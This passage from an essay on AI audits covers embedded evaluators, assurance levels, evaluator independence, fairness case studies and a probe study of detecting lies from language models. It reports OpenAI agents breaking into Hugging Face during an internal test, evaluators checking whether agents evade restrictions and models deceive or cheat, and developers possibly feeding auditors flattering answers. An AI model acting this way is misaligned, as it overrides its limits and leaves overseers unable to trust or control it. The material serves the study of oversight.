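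The risk that malicious users will pose as researchers is a stronger objection to the technical promise not to block researchers' accounts. A company has to decide whether to block an account while someone is using it, and a researcher who keeps asking a model for help with a weapon looks much like a person who wants the weapon. Longpre and colleagues admit that telling them apart is hard and suggest two ways to do it. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers beforehand, give them traceable access keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. Or the company could suspend the account first and let the researcher appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer.

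Vetting again requires researchers to get permission, though from a body with less stake in the result, and the authors concede that a company might accept only a few partners and exclude its critics. Researchers who rely on appeals need no permission in advance, but their work stops until someone decides the appeal. It would make sense to require vetting for tests that could produce dangerous instructions and rely on appeals for the rest, since a study of whether a chatbot treats women and men alike, for example, is of little use to a criminal.

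Raji and colleagues respond to concerns about rivals by arguing that auditors can examine a product without taking its secrets. Companies that enter NIST's face-recognition test run their models through a special interface that protects the models. Auditors who sold what they learned to a competitor could lose their credentials. Those safeguards suit auditors with privileged access. An uninvited auditor with an ordinary account sees only what any paying customer, including a rival, can see.

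## The case for agreed audits with inside access

An outsider with an ordinary account also can't see what a developer does with a model before selling it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so outsiders had no product to buy or website to scrape. Even evaluators invited by developers have often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that many risks depend on a developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and what staff do when the monitoring raises an alarm.

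Supporters of agreed audits conclude that developers have to give auditors inside access. But a developer that grants access can also restrict what the auditor sees and publishes, so supporters want a contract that guarantees both access and independence.

A small trial in March 2026 supports the argument for access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Customers don't interact with those systems, so testing the public product would be unlikely to have found the same faults.

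### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed version of this view. They define a frontier AI audit as one in which an outside body checks whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and measures the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. The audit covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

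Some supporters of agreed audits want auditors to examine the whole company, partly because of a conflict of interest. The company racing to release a model also decides whether it is too risky to release, and its safety staff may come under pressure to narrow their tests or approve the model early. A test of the model alone would probably miss this pressure, since a model can behave well in the test even if someone overruled the safety team.

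Audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". They describe their cost estimates for these levels as loose.

| Level | Evidence the auditor needs | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks of tests, plus the company's documents and formal statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
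| 2, moderate | Months of direct evidence, including proof that the tested model is the one in use | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; poor practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years of continuous monitoring, records of computing use, internal messages about safety, and interviews with any relevant employee | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
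| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections and several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The levels support very different conclusions. At level 1, an auditor might report finding no evidence, after three weeks of queries, that a system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could report that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. At level 3, it could rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. Level 4 is based partly on arms control, and the authors suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an AI safety agreement.

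Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 in the near term for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. Even level 3 would not satisfy someone who believes that the company would take any chance to deceive its auditors.

The rules on independence get stricter as auditors get more access. Level 1 requires only disclosure of conflicts of interest. Level 2 adds waiting periods for people who move between auditor and developer, and bars auditors from depending on one client for their income. At level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

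The proposal also addresses some of the developers' objections. To protect trade secrets, the company could show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team. The test environment would prevent the company from watching the tests and preparing a model for them. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. This rule matters most in a voluntary scheme because it gives companies a reason to cooperate when no law requires them to.

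### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluation applies the same idea to people who work inside the company. Charnock and colleagues would give them the access of employees who assess similar risks, or of senior researchers who try to keep models' behaviour in line with their developers' intentions. The evaluators would examine at least three things:

- whether the company's monitoring catches harmful behaviour by the AI agents it uses internally, and whether staff follow up
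- whether those agents can get around the restrictions on them
- whether models deceive or cheat at any stage of their development

A developer could refuse a request for information only if it gave the evaluator a specific reason. Charnock and colleagues concede that an evaluator working in the developer's office may come across secrets that have nothing to do with the audit. They suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, and limiting what they can take off the premises.

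Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluation in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly, partly because AI has begun to help build its own successors and partly because of the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, so Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators. A team such as METR would have "ongoing, employee-like access" and would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compares this to banking, where regulators' supervisors sometimes work alongside bank employees.

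In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and proposed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation. The other four are risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development overall.

By then METR had started work. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help attackers and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic decides what to leave out of its own reports on those grounds, so readers can't tell whether an omission was necessary or just convenient.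 An evaluator who has seen the missing material can, which is probably the best argument for having one.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but says it falls short of Altman's promise. He also notes that OpenAI did not mention that promise and presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors.

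The evaluators' own accounts support him. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI will decide whether they can see more. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships,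 and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

The four organisations also have different jobs. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks more like a second-party review.

Even so, the programme goes well beyond black-box access. Depending on the evaluation, it can include access to source code, training data and model versions saved during training.

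### The conditions in the open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum responded to Amodei's and Altman's promises within a week, publishing *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on 18 September. The letter sets five conditions and appeared with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which stand to gain the access the letter demands. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) names METR and Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, as members of the Forum.

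1. Evaluators must be independent and have full control over what they write. They must disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Frontier companies must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
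3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and able to speak to the board without a filter. The company can request redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, for example by suing them. Evaluators also need funding that would survive such findings.
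5. Evaluators should have the access of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. The company can make exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

OpenAI's programme does well on the second condition, poorly on the fifth, and has a mixed record on the third. Transluce can take a dispute to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because outsiders have no other way to learn about those models, and the Hugging Face attack began with an internal test.

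The letter doesn't require a company to act on what evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the exercise "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions. Charnock and colleagues would make a senior employee responsible for the company's response and have the company publish which recommendations it intends to adopt.

The signatories also ask developers to give independent researchers more access, because they don't want embedding to replace other scrutiny. This leaves room for audits that need no permission.

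### Whether insiders stay independent

Evaluators who work beside a company's staff may come to share its views or hope to work there. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports seeing advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one, and that if evaluators earned as much as the staff, the money would come from funders who are themselves invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company it audited before Enron collapsed in scandal.

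The same worry applies to the organisations behind the open letter. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces many of the Forum's members to the same charitable funders and notes that people move between them and the AI industry. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight and signed the letter, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) says that the employment check in AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, overlooks recent jobs and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

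Some of these conflicts of interest can be reduced. Waiting periods, which OpenAI's protocols include, make it harder for evaluators to move straight into jobs at the developer. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. But waiting periods don't change the difference in pay between the two jobs, and they could make it harder to recruit evaluators.

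There is also a little evidence on whether critical evaluators lose access. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and described conduct by OpenAI's agents that alarmed Amodei, but OpenAI still chose METR for its new programme. NPR reports that in November a METR assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's work prompted calls for regulation. Both cases are encouraging, but neither was a hard test of an evaluator's independence, which matters most when the evaluator has bad news that the company wants to keep quiet. The attack was already public, and Amodei had written in September that AI was starting to speed up its own development at Anthropic.

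### Who designs the oversight

Karpf also objects to letting developers shape the rules that will govern them. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, but says that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic and that the company can revise any part that gets in its way. He points out that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that banks face heavy fines for defying them. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

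Amodei partly answers this in his November essay by asking for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from liability. A company that wanted a weak law to protect it would want the opposite on both points. Developers also don't have to write the terms alone. The open letter came from evaluators and academics, who ask for more than OpenAI has granted.

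But Karpf's point about power still holds. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators eventually to take serious concerns to a government body if the company's own oversight fails to resolve them. Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, disputes go to the company's executives and then to a committee of its foundation's board, and OpenAI decides whether to grant further access.

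## Whether outsiders misjudge fairness and performance

Developers who want to limit outside access often say that outsiders get things wrong. Anyone can check this claim for some of the best-known audits, because the auditors published their methods and other researchers repeated the work. In three older disputes and one from 2026, the developer usually had at least one good point, but it rarely refuted the finding.

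### COMPAS

ProPublica built its audit of COMPAS from public records, without help from Northpointe. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the Broward County sheriff released two years of scores, and the reporters kept those of the 11,757 people scored before trial. They matched names and dates of birth to court records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

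COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and ProPublica treated both as predictions that the person would reoffend. On that basis, the false positive rate for Black defendants was about twice the rate for white defendants. In a regression that adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and actual reoffending, ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

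Northpointe, now trading as equivant, answered with a 37-page critique, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company mainly objected that ProPublica's error rates ignored the difference in base rates, the share of each group that reoffends. It preferred to compare predictive value, the share of predictions that come true, and ProPublica agreed that this was about 60% for higher-risk predictions in both groups.

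Both sides were right on their own measure. Chouldechova showed why with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate (the share of reoffenders whom the score misses), PPV the positive predictive value, and p the base rate (the share of the group that reoffends). The identity comes from counting people. The score correctly flags p(1 − FNR) of the group, and for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. Dividing the incorrect flags by 1 − p, the share who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

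Suppose a score has a predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In one group, 500 people reoffend. The score correctly flags 325 of them and wrongly flags 217 of the other 500, so the false positive rate is about 43%. In the other group, 400 people reoffend. The score correctly flags 260 of them and wrongly flags 173 of the other 600, so the false positive rate is about 29%.

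With Broward County's base rates of 51% and 39%, the same assumptions give false positive rates of 45% and 28%. ProPublica measured 45% and 23%. Most of the measured gap between the two groups therefore comes from the difference in base rates, and the rest comes mainly from COMPAS missing more white reoffenders. Northpointe could have equalised the false positive rates only by accepting unequal predictive values or unequal miss rates.

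Which measure matters more depends on what happens to the people flagged. Chouldechova shows that if a high score leads to a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates mean that people who would not have reoffended are punished more in one group than in the other. Broward County used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to hold before trial, which favours ProPublica's measure. If a high score led to a treatment programme instead, a false positive would do much less harm. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a test of fairness at all.

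Both sides also relied on arrests to measure reoffending. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the records exaggerate the difference in base rates, and reanalysing those records won't correct that error.

Northpointe's technical objections had mixed success. It said that counting medium scores as high-risk inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that counting only high scores widened the disparity, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as white ones to get a high score. Northpointe was right that one analysis contained overlapping time periods, but this affected four of 10,985 defendants. Some academics took the company's side. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, 2016) attributes ProPublica's conclusion to faulty statistics.

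The most serious mistake in ProPublica's data apparently went unreported until 2019. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had removed people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended. The data therefore included 998 (40%) too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

The mistake affects predictive value but not the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend. Barenstein found little change in the false negative rate, and if it stays near 37%, Chouldechova's identity implies that only about 52% of flags were correct, instead of 61%. So ProPublica's mistake didn't change its main finding, and it made COMPAS look better on the measure that Northpointe preferred. It also inflated both groups' base rates, though the identity holds at any base rate.

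ProPublica's regression is less reliable, partly because of Northpointe's secrecy. The company's guide for practitioners gives an equation in which the risk of violence changes linearly with age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, say that the relationship is curved in the Florida data, and that misunderstandings of this kind caused errors in ProPublica's analysis. An analysis that models age incorrectly can mistake an effect of age for an effect of race. Northpointe replied that the equation was an informal description.

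Secrecy also caused confusion about COMPAS's inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant complained that a 2018 study had described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when most of them assess a person's needs and don't affect the risk score. The company was right, but it could have prevented the misunderstanding by publishing the model. Rudin and colleagues add that they could find the flaws in ProPublica's work only because ProPublica had published its data and code.

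Northpointe seems to have changed little. In 2020 Rudin and colleagues reported that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent. But Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft report for a jail in New Mexico, says the weights remain proprietary and hundreds of jurisdictions use COMPAS. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, who also represented the company in its exchange with Rudin, did the jail's previous validation in 2020. equivant's *Risk/Needs Assessments* lists racial bias as a "myth" and cites a 2016 Wisconsin ruling that judges may consider the scores if they follow certain cautions.

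Neither ProPublica nor Northpointe measured whether COMPAS made sentencing better or worse. Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compared more than 10,000 Broward County court records from before and after COMPAS was introduced in *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*. They estimate that it reduced confinement for both Black and white defendants but widened the gap between the two groups. Officials who want fewer people locked up and officials who want racial equality could also draw opposite conclusions from this result.

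### Face analysis

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced one from photographs of members of parliament. They ran the photographs through products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, with the same access as any paying software developer. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

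The auditors sent the results to the companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before publication, without telling any of them which competitors they had tested. IBM responded publicly to the findings and released a new version within 66 days. Buolamwini presented IBM's updated results alongside her own when the study came out. Microsoft took 189 days to release a new version and announced its improvements, while Megvii took 190 days and made no comparable public statement.

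Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The gap in this table is the difference, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
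| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |

They also tested two companies that the original audit had left out. Amazon's error rate was 8.66% overall and 31.37% for darker-skinned women. Kairos, a smaller company, had error rates of 6.60% overall and 22.50% for darker-skinned women.

This comparison suggests that the audit caused the improvements but doesn't prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The difference in improvement between groups is better evidence. The three audited companies cut their error rates by 18 to 30 percentage points for darker-skinned women, and by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men. This would be expected if their engineers had worked on the fault the audit described, though the error rates for lighter-skinned men also had little room to fall. The companies couldn't have trained their software on the auditors'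 test set, because the auditors hadn't shared it.

Amazon disputed the follow-up study in January 2019, saying that the auditors had tested the wrong task on an old version of its software and used the wrong confidence threshold.

Amazon was right that guessing a person's gender is different from matching a face to a name, and an error rate for one can't be read as an error rate for the other. But Amazon also sold gender classification, so the finding still described a fault in its product. NIST's later tests of face recognition showed that the problem also occurred in matching across the industry.

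The objection about versions was reasonable but did not show that Amazon had fixed the fault. Amazon said it had run an up-to-date version on similar photographs of politicians, compared them with a million other faces, and found no false matches. This test was of face matching, so it couldn't show whether the software still mistook darker-skinned women for men.

Amazon also said that police should act only on matches with a confidence of at least 99%. An audit of police use should apply that threshold if police do. But the software's default was 80%, and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then Amazon's best-known police customer, said that it did not set a threshold. Amazon's criticism was therefore based on how the product was supposed to be used, which was not how this customer used it.

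In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling theirs to American police. Science Borealis, a Canadian science blog, reports these decisions alongside the audit results. The audits gave campaigners evidence, but the timing suggests that the protests mattered more to the companies' decisions.

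### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. Epic, which supplies many American hospitals with electronic records systems, sells a model that monitors those records and warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis.

In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested the first version on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic reported between 0.76 and 0.83. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays, but only 12% of those alarms were correct, and it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

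Epic replied that the test was hypothetical and left out the tuning hospitals do before they switch the model on. It said the auditors had chosen a low threshold, which might suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, while ward staff would want a higher one to reduce false alarms.

That criticism is fair for the alarm figures, but AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a different threshold can't explain the drop to 0.63. Hospitals could tune little else. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression with fixed coefficients, so every hospital used the same formula.

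Test results do depend heavily on setting and method. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first version produced figures from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Hospitals have different patients, and researchers differ in how they define sepsis and which of a patient's many scores they count. A score that rises after a doctor has ordered antibiotics will look accurate, but it comes too late to be a useful warning.

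One bad result might therefore have reflected one hospital, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of several Epic models, including those that predict readmission and missed appointments. The models' performance was lower and more variable than Epic had reported.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It is trained on each hospital's own data and uses a widely accepted definition of sepsis. Whatever Epic's reasons for the revision, the new version replaced the fixed formula that had weakened the company's argument about tuning.

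The newer model performs much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. But results varied widely between institutions, and staff had to handle many alarms, most of which were still false.

A vendor can truthfully report a high AUROC while nurses rightly complain about false alarms, because most patients don't develop sepsis. The base rate is also why COMPAS could look fair and unfair at once. If 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, an alarm that catches 40 of them and wrongly flags only 10% of the rest will still produce 95 false alarms, more than two for every correct one.

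### ChatGPT Health and medical emergencies

A similar dispute arose in 2026 over ChatGPT Health, an OpenAI service that answers medical questions. In March, Gesund.at's *ChatGPT Health* (2026), an article on an Austrian site for doctors, reported that the first independent safety analysis had found the service unreliable at recognising emergencies and responding to suicidal thoughts.

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York had doctors write 60 cases. They then varied details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played down the symptoms, and collected 960 answers from ChatGPT Health. In just over half of the cases that the doctors considered emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

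OpenAI welcomed outside research but said that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service, and that the company keeps updating the model. These objections resemble Epic's point about tuning and Amazon's about versions. The point about typical use is plausible, since a chatbot in a longer conversation can ask about a symptom the patient forgot to mention. But real use could also be worse than the test, because a frightened patient may leave out a detail that a doctor writing a test case would include.

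Outsiders can settle part of this by running the same cases as conversations. They can't find out how often real users with an emergency got bad advice, because OpenAI holds those conversations, and even OpenAI would need to know what happened to the users afterwards. Until someone does that work, the study is good evidence of a fault in the answers, but only weak evidence of how many people that fault harms.

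### How developers respond

Developers' responses to these audits fall into five types, and each leaves outsiders with something different to check.

| Response | Example | What outsiders still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Megvii in the months after Gender Shades | Whether the company is doing anything about the fault |
| Dispute | Northpointe over COMPAS; OpenAI over ChatGPT Health | Whether the objection changes the result |
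| Quiet repair | Megvii's new version | Whether the fault has gone, and who still uses the old version |
| Public repair | IBM and Microsoft after Gender Shades | Whether the company's new figures hold up in someone else's test |
| Withdrawal | IBM's exit from face recognition | Whether customers have stopped using the product |

A company can respond in more than one of these ways. Epic disputed the Michigan study and then released a substantially different model. Amazon disputed the audit of its face analysis and later stopped selling face recognition to the police. A public dispute therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a developer will change its product. If a developer says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has fixed the problem until someone repeats the test, as Raji and Buolamwini did with Megvii.

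The type of fault probably affects the response too. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii could reduce their errors for darker-skinned women without making the software worse for anyone else, so they had no reason to defend the old results. Northpointe could not have equalised its false positive rates without giving up equality on another measure, and it had a respectable argument for preserving that equality.

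## How much access an audit needs

The auditors of COMPAS and of face-analysis software worked from outside, yet their main findings survived years of criticism. This supports Google's claim that auditors can learn a lot from a system's inputs and outputs. How much they can learn depends on their question, and researchers have recently begun to measure it.

### What an outsider can measure

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a system makes more mistakes about women than about men. The auditor sends it cases with known answers, works out the error rate for each group and subtracts one from the other. Chance affects both rates. With n cases in each group and error rates near p, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

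m = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p(1 − p)/n is the variance of one group's measured error rate. It counts twice because the auditor subtracts one uncertain rate from another. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which has 95% of its values within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. Solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × 2p(1 − p)/m²

If both error rates are near 10% and the auditor wants to estimate the gap to within 2 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.18/0.0004, or about 1,730 cases per group. An auditor who measured error rates of 12% for women and 9% for men could report a gap of 3 points, give or take 2. Halving the margin to 1 point would take four times as many cases, about 6,900 per group. The queries may cost little, but someone has to determine the right answer for every case, and for a medical system that could mean paying doctors to read thousands of records.

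An auditor can do all this with an ordinary account, but it measures only the size of the gap. It doesn't show whether the cause is thin training data, a badly chosen threshold or a filter the developer added later. The result also applies only to the mix of cases the auditor sent, which may differ from the mix in actual use. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

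An auditor needs many queries to find a rare failure. If a system fails on a share q of queries, the chance that n random queries all miss the failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3/q queries, or about 300,000 for a failure that happens once in 100,000 queries. A fault that appears only after one particular phrase may never turn up in random testing.

The calculation also assumes that the developer passes on the system's real answers. A dishonest developer could recognise the auditor's account and send back more flattering answers.

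### Trading access for data and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested whether more data or computing power can make up for missing access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. Each probe received some information about a model and had to answer one audit question. They varied how much of the model the probe could see, the number of queries it received, and its size, which stood in for the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times and drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well. If a probe with little access and many queries matches one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor could in principle substitute one for the other.

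At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the score or probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added the hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output.

| | Fairness gap | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's task | Estimate a model's demographic parity gap | Spot answers that belong to a different input | Spot false replies from a model that knows better |
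| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Data | 4–100 queries per estimate | 1–1,400 queries per model | 100–3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500–200,000 | 500–100,000 | About 1,200–30,000 |
| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

For the fairness task, the researchers used artificial data to train some classifiers with large demographic parity gaps and others with small ones. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error of the estimated gap by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries, and seeing inside the model cut it by only 1 to 3. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone and mainly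 needs more of them.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A probe that saw only the yes-or-no answer had an AUROC of about 0.50, the same as guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Averaged over all data and computing budgets, adding the score behind the answer raised the AUROC by 0.08. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first layer by 0.05, bringing it to about 0.69. Detection therefore required access to more than the answer, but on average this access did not make it reliable. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

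The result also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues chose false answers that the model gave with about the same confidence as the real ones. When they skipped this step, the score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly. The experiment also leaves out a defence available to outside auditors, who can send the same queries from accounts the developer doesn't recognise and compare the answers.

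The classifiers in both tasks each took five inputs and had fewer than 900 parameters, while the largest language model in the third task has 72 billion. The researchers also trained the probes on more than a thousand similar models for which they already knew the right answers, and no real auditor has a comparable set. The fairness finding should still hold for larger systems, because it follows from the definition of the gap. There is less reason to expect the effects to be the same size in those systems, particularly for swapped answers.

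The lie-detection task used real language models and transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public dataset of honest and dishonest replies. A user asked the model whether a statement was true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. Hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the hidden instructions. The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probes.

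| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same plus one hidden layer near the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Nearly all the benefit of access to the model's internals came with the first hidden layer the probe was given. With that layer, 100 transcripts gave slightly better results than 3,000 without it. More computing power helped little. Making the probe 25 times larger improved results by at most 0.035, and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, did about as well as the best probes.

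The averages don't show the large differences between models. With 3,000 transcripts, smaller probes given only the text scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so full access added 0.21 for Mistral but 0.08 for Gemma. An access rule based on one of these models could easily require too much or too little access for the other.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. In these new settings, the model falsely denied having information when a user announced a harmful purpose, gave such a user a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, or described its own character falsely. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training transcripts often made these results worse, and more access also made them worse for some kinds of lies.

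Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned to recognise a model that had been told to lie. That would explain why Llama's probe performed best on false self-descriptions, since some of those models had also been told to lie. This seriously limits the probes' usefulness to auditors, who worry mostly about lies that nobody asked for. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 on a known kind of lie could give a developer or an auditor a lot of false confidence.

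### Searching for hidden behaviour

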